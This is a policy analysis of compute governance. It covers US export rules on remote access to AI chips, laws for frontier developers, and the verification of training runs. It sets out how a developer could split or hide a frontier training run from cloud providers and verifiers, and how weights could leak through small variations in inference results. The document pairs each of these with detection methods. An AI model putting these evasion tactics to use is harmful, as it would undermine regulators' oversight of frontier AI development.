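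National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies. In May 2025, BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier or cloud provider knew that its chips would train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied only if the company knew the model's eventual use, which chip readings and billing records don't show.

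Freshfields advised in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) that US export controls did not generally stop data centres from renting advanced chips to customers in countries that could not import them. A provider in Southeast Asia could therefore know that its customer was Chinese and training a large model, and still have no general duty to tell the US government.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is the clearest recent example. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a US agency began to map how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. The providers presumably already had the names and chip counts the agency wanted, since they had to bill their customers. Claims about other companies are weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations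 that Alibaba and ByteDance prefer to train their language models in Southeast Asia, and reports that Moonshot was apparently trying to rent capacity in Europe. Neither report shows what the providers asked their customers or observed.

Nvidia imposed its own conditions on data-centre operators before the law changed. Citing CNBC, Tom's Hardware reports that operators had to sell 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers and join Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to remain official partners. The 51% rule requires operators to know where their customers come from, but it does little to prevent a large run. An operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, and 33,000 are enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

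### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) sets out the rule's main duties.

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will give Chinese or other embargoed customers remote access to a large amount of computing power. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability.
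- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers of this kind, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.
- The rule also applies when someone else uses rented chips to train a model for an embargoed customer.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 16,000.

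12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs 44 times as many chips, so any Chinese customer attempting one at a single provider would be far above the threshold. The provider can comply with the basic rule without recognising training, because it needs only the number of chips, which it knows, and the customer's ownership, which it has to investigate. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises companies to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries.

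Two parts of the rule do depend on the job itself. Companies may use the chips for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content, without a licence if they report this to BIS. A provider would have to trust its customer's description of the job or compare it with traffic and power readings. If a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners trains a model for a Chinese client, the provider's records are unlikely to reveal the client.

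The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently on the premise that it lacked that authority under existing law. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but was still pending in the Senate in November. The bill would not itself impose duties on providers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

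According to National Law Review, BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals. That rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets the phrase as covering computing power as well as chips. Under that interpretation, providers that relied on the 2009 opinion may have been breaking the law for three years.

In January 2026, another American rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed the conditions for selling certain chips to China. It requires the buyer to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A US official would find it hard to confirm that a data centre in China was carrying out these checks.

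### Laws that apply to developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, which the Act defines as the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty to notify the Commission.

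California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, likewise applies to the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required the operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, assess whether they intended to do so, and keep the records for seven years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also regulates developers, not the cloud providers they use.

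A developer that evades one of these laws therefore does not also have to hide the run from its cloud provider. A provider that notices the run can lawfully keep the information to itself until an authority with the necessary powers asks for it.

### Privacy and competition

The main privacy objection to stronger duties is that governments could misuse the information. Heim and colleagues give examples from both sides of the US-China rivalry. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist its intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Foreign customers might therefore avoid a cloud whose operator reports to Washington or Beijing.

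Heim and colleagues reply that frontier training concerns a small number of companies, while data protection laws mainly protect individuals. A provider could also keep the detailed records and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good answer for the largest customers. Searching for deliberately hidden runs would affect more customers, since even 3,200 H100s at peak speed could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, but it would still leave out ordinary users. For foreign customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

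Heavier regulation could also favour the biggest clouds, because small providers have fewer customers to share the cost of checks and classifiers. The authors expect a limited effect on competition because their proposals cover only providers that can host very large jobs. They also suggest that public bodies could help develop open-source tools. A harder problem is that some providers compete with their own tenants. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training Gemini, and a duty to inspect large jobs could give it an official reason to study a rival's training schedule.

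Sharing reports among providers would spread that information further. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. That would protect a typical company but do little for a frontier developer, because so few customers can pay for 165,000 chips that competitors could guess which one an identifier referred to. Sending reports only to a regulator would reveal less to competitors, but the regulator would have to do the matching itself.

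Developers might also move their training to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues propose that governments sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight, and warn that this could damage the American chip industry. The November 2026 rule applies a narrower version of this idea, using American control over chips to impose duties on data centres abroad. It cannot cover data centres outside US jurisdiction that run entirely on Chinese chips.

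## Splitting a run across accounts, providers or sites

Most reporting rules, existing or proposed, depend on how much computation a developer uses for one model. If a developer divides a run among providers, each provider has records of only its part. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with breaking up large bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit.

A developer can split a training run into parts and carry them out one after another in different accounts or at the same time with different providers. A company with its own fleet can also spread a run over several of its sites.

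| Arrangement | Speed | Reliability | Model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive parts in different accounts | Hours lost at each move | The next cluster must be free on time | Unchanged |
| Simultaneous parts with different providers | More computation for the same result | One failed part need not stop the others | Slightly worse in some tests, unknown at frontier scale |
| One owner's sites, synchronised at every step | Depends on the links between sites | A fault at one site can stop them all | Unchanged |

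Seferis and Fist consider it easiest to split a run into consecutive parts because the training itself hardly changes. One account saves a checkpoint and another continues from it. Copying a 12 TB checkpoint to another provider at 10 Gbps takes less than three hours.

However, this does not reduce the number of chips in use on any given day. The Grok 4-sized run would still need 165,000 linked H100s for 100 days, so each provider hosting part of it would receive the same conspicuous request for capacity, but for a shorter period. The developer could use fewer chips for longer, but would lose money by going past Epoch AI's economic limit of about nine months. Seferis and Fist assume a more patient developer, with a limit of about 18 months.

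Running parts of the training at the same time with different providers reduces the number of chips needed at each one. But the copies of the model must exchange updates over much slower links than those inside a cluster, so the developer has to make them communicate less.

### How low-communication training works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method for splitting a run, which lets separate groups of chips train one model while communicating only occasionally.

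1. Every group starts from the same weights, w.
2. Each group m trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps and ends with slightly different weights, w_m.
3. The groups calculate how far each has moved, d_m = w − w_m, and average the results: d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M.
4. Every group applies the average to the shared weights, in its simplest form w_new = w − η·d, and the cycle starts again.

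With eight groups, the method performed as well as conventional training and needed 500 times less communication. The models in these early tests had at most about a billion weights.

However, the groups' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, so their average is less useful than one made at every step. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the effect on models of different sizes, with the groups combining their updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with conventional training (lower is better).

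| Weights in the model | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted that with two groups the method would beat conventional training above a few billion weights, and runs with 4 and 10 billion weights confirmed this.

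Making up a 1.1% higher loss would take about a quarter more computation. This estimate extrapolates from the same experiments, in which moving from a conventionally trained model with 1.3 billion weights to one with 2.4 billion took 3.4 times the computation and lowered the loss by 5.4%. The Grok 4-sized run would then need about 208,000 H100s instead of 165,000, in eight groups of 26,000. Each group would occupy 5% of a site like Stargate Abilene, compared with 32% for the undivided run. The true increase is probably smaller, because the penalty was still falling at the largest size in the table, but nobody has measured the penalty for a frontier model.

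Google has since found a way for the groups to train without waiting for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program merges whatever updates have arrived and sends the result back while the groups continue training. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well on text and image tests as conventionally trained ones. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 groups.

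The new method also loses less training time to hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, the groups spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that continues without its failed chips. The actual experiments used only thousands of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), gives 27% for conventional training, which matches the paper's figure for a weaker version of conventional training that cannot continue until the failed chips recover.

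With the new method, a fault interrupts only one group of chips, so an investigator would learn the size of that group from repair records and activity readings, but not the size of the whole run.

The new method also makes a run less limited by the size of the largest cluster. One test began with four groups and repeatedly added up to twelve more when spare chips were assumed to be available. Adding all twelve cut training time to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for conventional training with the same extra chips. A company could therefore use spare capacity scattered around its fleet.

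### The largest demonstrations

Public low-communication runs are still far smaller than frontier runs. The table estimates their computation with a standard formula, 6 × weights × tokens.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
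| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join over the internet, and at most 20 participants contributed to each round, which makes 160 chips at eight each. Participants trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

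Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLM360 K2, a model of similar size trained on an ordinary cluster, scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense prediction, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and K2 scored 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models used different training data and recipes. Still, the results show that a low-communication run at this scale can produce a competent model. Psyche Consilience, by contrast, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

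Pluralis-8B had many more participants. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, took part over 40 days, and that the training loss closely followed that of a centralised reference run. But the model was small, and training it took about a twentieth of the computation used for Covenant-72B.

The largest run in the table grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the gap with the frontier has not clearly narrowed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 200 times as large as the largest one in the table. The obstacle may be money as much as technique, since volunteers cannot match a frontier developer's budget.

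### A simulated run on many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates what it would cost a well-funded developer to train on sites too small for a regulator to register. The simulation uses the strictest rule proposed so far, which would require the registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated sites stay below that limit, have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and may run for up to 740 days.

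| Computation, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Centralised run that would give the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The values in the last column are lower for the larger runs because small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for far longer than is efficient.

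At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as centralised training. The difference is much larger at 10²⁶ FLOP, where a distributed run takes 740 days with about 75,000 H100s across all sites. Using the earlier formula for fleet shares, a single cluster would need about 4,500 H100s to finish in the same time.

Rahman concludes that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and match current frontier models. The simulation supports the claim about thresholds much better than the one about frontier models. Its 10²⁶ FLOP run produces a model about as good as one from a centralised run the size of GPT-4's, and Grok 4's run was 24 times larger than GPT-4's.

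The simulation's main efficiency estimates also come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extrapolates them to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman is confident that the thresholds can be crossed but considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. A developer would also need enough fresh training data and a reason to wait two years. Rahman's 740-day limit assumes that regulation has slowed AI progress, and at present rates the same calculation gives about four and a half months.

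Hiding a run in a cloud fleet differs from spreading it across these small, unregistered sites because the cloud provider has a record of every chip it rents out, and the developer can rent blocks much larger than 16 chips. Splitting a run among a few cloud accounts would therefore waste far less computation than Rahman's largest case, but every part would leave a contract and an invoice.

Among possible countermeasures, Rahman rates a registry of chips that can verify their location as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. Rewards for whistleblowers would also work well against private developers, because hundreds of sites take many more people to install and maintain than one data centre. Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring lowest, since even a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need less bandwidth at each site than an average American household connection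 provides.

*The Closing Window* (2026) likewise suggests that internet companies could look for suspicious data transfers but warns that skilled operators might evade detection. Both works also propose limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. Rahman estimates such a limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for the same model quality.

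### One owner, several sites

Large companies already openly train models across sites. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023 on chips in several data centres, and OpenAI has said it pre-trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network to let its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same job.

Conventional training across sites needs very fast links. Suppose two sites train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 together and synchronise every 10 seconds. Each site first combines the gradients from its own copies of the model, then sends the result to the other site.

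1.34 TB ÷ 10 seconds = 134 GB/s, or about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction

Traffic between the sites would keep three 400 Gbps links busy for the whole run, and larger models or shorter steps would need more. The owner has to lay or lease the fibre and install equipment at both ends. Network planners and fibre suppliers would know about the connection, but a cloud company also has ordinary reasons to connect its sites. A heavy flow between the AI clusters at two sites that continues day and night for months is stronger evidence.

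Such links can cover long distances. Rahman cites an Epoch AI illustration in which 4,800 km of fibre joins 23 data centres drawing 10 gigawatts in total, about five times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also expects that developers may train across more clusters once they can no longer make runs last longer. Traffic between clusters would then become more common and less suspicious.

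Low-communication training removes much of this evidence. Douillard reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, and says existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide this, so a company would not need to build a special network. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same distance. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. A 12-billion-weight model is tiny by frontier standards, but an owner with several large sites would need to split the run into only a few groups, and the quality penalty is smallest when there are few groups.

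Spreading a run over several sites would hide its total size better than it would hide the fact that training is happening. The chips within each site would still synchronise at every step, so their traffic and power use would probably still rise and fall with the training steps. A verifier would find several medium-sized training jobs and have to establish that they belong together, but the owner holds all the records that could show this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies should also monitor and record their own internal use of computing power.

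### How providers could detect a divided run

When a run is split among cloud accounts, the providers hold the evidence. Seferis and Fist propose that they compare three measurements of each job with set limits:

- the total number of operations its chips could have performed
- the number of operations per second
- the bandwidth between its machines

A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two counts as potentially training, and a job below all three counts as something else. The limit for total operations would be far below the legal threshold (10²⁴ FLOP for a threshold of 10²⁶), so that the provider notices parts of a run as well as complete runs.

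The provider then adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If any total exceeds the legal threshold or a limit on operations per second, the provider refers the customer for inspection.

Consecutive jobs are fairly easy to catch this way, because splitting a run over time changes neither its total operations nor its speed. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job can add activity but can't reduce the computation it needs. That argument is sound for computation but weaker for bandwidth, because low-communication training drastically reduces the bandwidth a run needs.

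The proposal would produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want the limit on speed to be so low that nobody below it could finish a frontier run in less than three to four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP in three years, the limit would be about 1,060 H100s at peak speed. Renting that many would cost between $14 million and $28 million a year at the prices Denain and Wu used. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because very few companies can finance frontier training, but far more can afford to rent 1,060 chips, and inference services of that size would also need inspection.

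The paper argues from stated assumptions, without testing the method, measuring real jobs or estimating how often the method would fail. It identifies one case of failure, in which developers could train the parts almost independently, for example by training a model's experts separately and combining them at the end. There would then be little data exchange to detect.

They also wrote that cutting traffic by a factor of 1,000 or more would still leave a large, detectable flow. Covenant-72B cut it by a factor of about 2,200, compared with sending the full gradient at every step at two bytes per weight. Each participant sent one in 64 values at 14 bits each, about 2 GB per round of 30 steps.

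Covenant's traffic would still have triggered the 2 GB-an-hour alarm that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed after their July 2026 experiment. Each participant uploaded nearly 6 GB an hour and, with 20 contributors, downloaded more than 100 GB an hour. But traffic volume would be a poor way to detect training in larger accounts. By the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a busy inference service on 26,000 chips could exchange about 1.8 TB an hour with its users, probably more than low-communication training on the same number of chips.

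The traffic's destination and timing would be more useful. An inference service exchanges data with many users at irregular moments, whereas training groups contact a few fixed addresses at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist therefore consider any job suspicious if it looks like training but regularly exchanges data with the outside. Cursor's coding model is a lawful example, so the pattern would justify asking the customer about the job but would not prove a violation.

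Covenant's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's online storage and never connected to each other directly. A cloud provider looking for traffic between participants would have found none, but Cloudflare's records would have shown all of them.

### Combining the records

Seferis and Fist's method examines one customer at a time, so it can add up jobs in different accounts only if the provider knows the accounts belong together. The customer details Heim and colleagues list might show that two accounts share a director, a payment source or an owner. If the developer uses unrelated companies or false identities, the provider has to rely on traffic and the dates jobs start and stop.

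A customer who split a run across providers would go unnoticed, even using the same name at each, unless somebody compared the providers' records. Seferis and Fist suggest pseudonymous identifiers, but these would work only if each customer had the same identifier at every provider. A central body would have to issue them, and it would know the customers' names.

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is also weaker when a run is split. Few companies can supply 165,000 linked chips, but more can supply 26,000. A scheme that covered only the providers able to host a whole frontier run could miss smaller ones that host parts of a split run.

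Each part would still be a large purchase. Renting 26,000 H100s for 100 days would cost between $94 million and $187 million. A developer with eight such accounts would have to negotiate eight contracts and work with eight support teams, any of which might ask questions. At each provider, the developer would appear on a short list of the biggest accounts. If a regulator received those lists with dates, chip counts and owners, it could look for customers whose jobs overlapped or followed each other, then ask for those customers' traffic records.

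No general law requires providers to send such lists, as the previous section explained. Each of the eight providers could therefore recognise a large training job, find nothing unlawful about it and never learn about the other seven. The American rule on remote access for Chinese customers is harder to avoid by splitting, because its threshold is equivalent to only 750 H100s. A Chinese developer's account with 26,000 H100s would be at about 35 times that threshold, so the provider would need a licence whether or not it knew about the other accounts.

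## When the owner of the fleet is the one hiding the run

A developer that splits a run among eight cloud providers leaves records with eight companies that have no reason to lie for it. An owner that trains on its own chips can alter every record, so a verifier has to test the records against evidence the owner does not control.

### Evidence outside the owner's control

Ordinary audits start from the owner's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which a cloud provider compiles its allocation logs and billing records, then calculates each customer's total FLOP from the number of chips and their peak speed, utilisation and active time. A verifier can look up the peak speed, but the other three figures come from the provider. The audit works when an honest provider checks its customers, but an owner hiding its own run could supply false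 figures.

| Evidence | Who else holds it? | Value against a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule, budgets, internal accounts | Nobody | A claim to test |
| Routine chip readings | Nobody | A claim to test, unless the chip protects and signs them |
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers, customs, banks | An upper limit on computing power |
| Electricity supply | The power company | Total use, but not what the chips did |
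| Meters and network taps that the verifier installs | The verifier | Strong, if the owner cannot bypass them |
| Inspections | The verifier | Number and location of chips, signs of tampering |
| Staff knowledge | The staff | Possibly decisive, if someone talks |

Some of this evidence is available without the owner's consent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the access they need. A foreign government can study customs data, large payments, satellite images and energy use by itself, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre. Wasil and colleagues think inspections would probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips also kept logs of their activity. Without logs, an inspector can count the chips but cannot tell what they ran before the visit.

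Purchase records show how much chip time the owner has to explain. The Grok 4-sized run would take about 3% of Google's chips for 100 days, so a verifier would have to account for almost 97% of the fleet's time to rule it out. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to account for more than 99%. At a single site the size of Stargate Abilene, accounting for 68% would rule out the Grok 4-sized run and 94% would rule out the smaller one, so checking each site separately is much easier than checking the fleet as a whole.

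### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance by itself, and using several would protect against the failure of any one.

| Layer | What goes in | What the verifier checks | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of every job | Whether the records match the declared work and none is missing | Any job, if the owner breaks the chip's security |
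| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips or machines | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Traffic inside a machine, if the taps are outside it |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings, declared jobs, saved results | Whether the declared work is real and explains the chips' activity | Hidden work smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any part of the owner's account | A violation known only to loyal staff |
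| Interviews | Answers from staff | Whether the answers agree with each other and the declarations | Convincing lies |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, access to computers | Any part of the owner's account | Whatever the owner protects well |

The chip layer would make readings hard to falsify.

1. The chip starts only with approved system software, a feature called secure boot.
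2. That software records each job and signs the record with a secret key that the owner cannot read.
3. The chip counts the records it has signed, so the owner cannot delete one unnoticed.
4. The verifier asks for the count and includes a fresh random number in its request. The chip signs its answer together with that number, so the owner cannot send an old answer.

This would prevent an owner from replaying readings from a permitted job, the tactic Gargiulo and Kulp feared. But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

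Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between AI chips, so using them doesn't require trusting the chips. A tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from those samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

Power meters have the opposite gap. They can show that chips were busy but, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge, cannot confirm that the chips did the declared work. Baker and colleagues therefore combine meters with partial re-runs of that work.

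1. The verifier uses its own meters to count the hours in which chips were active.
2. It re-runs random pieces of the declared jobs to confirm that they are real, and counts the FLOP those jobs required.
3. It divides that number by the FLOP an efficiently used chip completes in an hour. The result is the number of chip-hours the declared work explains.
4. It investigates if too many chip-hours remain unexplained.

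The third step is the weakest because utilisation varies so much. Suppose the owner of a site with 510,000 H100s honestly runs all of them at 35% utilisation, while the verifier assumes 50%. The declared work would then account for only 357,000 chips, and the other 153,000 would look like a hidden run. If the verifier assumed 35% and the owner secretly achieved 50%, the owner could finish the declared work on 357,000 chips. The remaining 153,000 could complete 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than the estimate for Grok 4.

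Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest owners reach the efficient rate, perhaps with compensation, and comparing each job's power pattern with the one the verifier expects. They consider this kind of accounting most suitable where a small undeclared share does little harm.

The three layers that rely on people need less new technology. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting technicians and suppliers. Whistleblowers need a safe way to talk, since an owner could monitor their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the owner to regularly send employees to an office secured by the verifier, where they could privately compare the owner's declarations with what they know.

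As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who in 2016 exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customer funds and together received $83 million. A state could do more than a bank to restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group. AI that automates engineering work could also reduce the number of people who have to know about it.

### Chip-hours and inspections

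*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar way to rule out a large run, but starts with the chips' location.

1. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
2. They exclude sites that could not support a large run.
3. The remaining sites keep a register of what their chips do, and the verifier re-runs part of that work in a data centre that both sides trust.
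4. Each site shows that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation.

Low-communication training weakens the second step because it lets many small sites work together. The report suggests that sites with as few as about 5,000 chips may need monitoring. It also describes the argument in the fourth step as difficult to make with most methods of classifying workloads.

One alternative is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and a protective enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. It argues that until such devices exist, closer physical access can often serve the same purpose.

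### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

The verifier also needs records that the owner cannot change after learning which jobs will be checked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

1. All traffic to and from the outside passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's address information and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the owner cannot hide messages in them.
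3. It turns the contents into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and nobody can work back from it to the data.
4. The verifier receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the owner the same signal, so the owner can check that nothing else leaves.
5. The owner stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

The verifier can later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them. If the owner has deleted or changed that data, it cannot produce a match for the hashes. The 2026 paper leaves re-running jobs to others. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how this could work.

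1. The owner puts the requested data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility, together with a description of the job, including the model and software it used.
2. One computer that the verifier trusts and another that the owner trusts each check the data against the hashes and re-run the job.
3. The two computers compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree.

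If data is missing or does not match its hash, the owner has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the description may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the verifier has to investigate. The verifier also has to investigate if the two computers disagree. Cankaya warns that an owner could blame every mismatch on a fault, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate.

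Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving, and fingerprints would not directly reveal the run itself. The owner could train a model without sending unusual traffic across the boundary and keep the finished weights on site. Taps on the network between the chips would help detect such a run, and the researchers are studying them separately. The design also assumes that guards and inspections prevent the owner from adding a secret connection.

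The gateway would not stop every leak either. Inference results vary slightly between runs, so a re-run has to allow for small differences, and an owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second.

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bits per token = 40 megabits per second, or 5 MB/s

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in under three days. The researchers' main countermeasure is to make inference exactly repeatable, which DeepSeek has reportedly done in one of its models with little loss of speed.

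### Checking a random sample

Re-running every job would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose 1% of a cluster's records are false and the verifier checks 500. The chance that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

probability of finding at least one false record = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The result hardly depends on whether the cluster has a hundred thousand records or a billion.

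Disguising a frontier run as other work would often mean falsifying more than 1% of a fleet's records. If every record covers the same amount of chip time, hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would mean falsifying about 6.5% of the records at Stargate Abilene. The verifier would then need 69 checks for a 99% chance of finding a false record. In a fleet the size of Google's, the share would be about 0.7% and the verifier would need about 660 checks.

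These probabilities hold only if the records are complete. If the owner leaves out the hidden run, every record in the sample can be true, and checking more records will not help. The verifier has to establish completeness another way, such as by comparing the records with its own meters or with signed counts from the chips. The owner also has to commit to the records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose.

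The calculation also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If only half did, the chance of detection would fall from 99.3% to about 92%. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that replaying saved training states takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs would give a firmer guarantee, but they require a lot of computation.

Random checks are also weak against a training history that is false in only a few places. A 100-day run that saves its state every half hour has 4,800 stretches between saved copies. If only one stretch is false, 500 checks have about a 10% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend re-running a sample of stretches and also testing every stretch in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

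An owner might also overstate how much computation its declared jobs needed and use the extra chip time for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and unnecessary calculations, and requiring the owner to reproduce intermediate results. They consider unnecessary calculations the hardest to detect.

### Objections and replies

Owners will object that inspectors could steal their trade secrets, since re-running a job requires the code, weights and data. Baker and colleagues propose keeping these inside a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, while the owner would control the room around them and limit what could leave, possibly to a single "pass" or "fail". This would protect the owner's files but require considerable trust in the room's security, and an owner with state secrets might still refuse.

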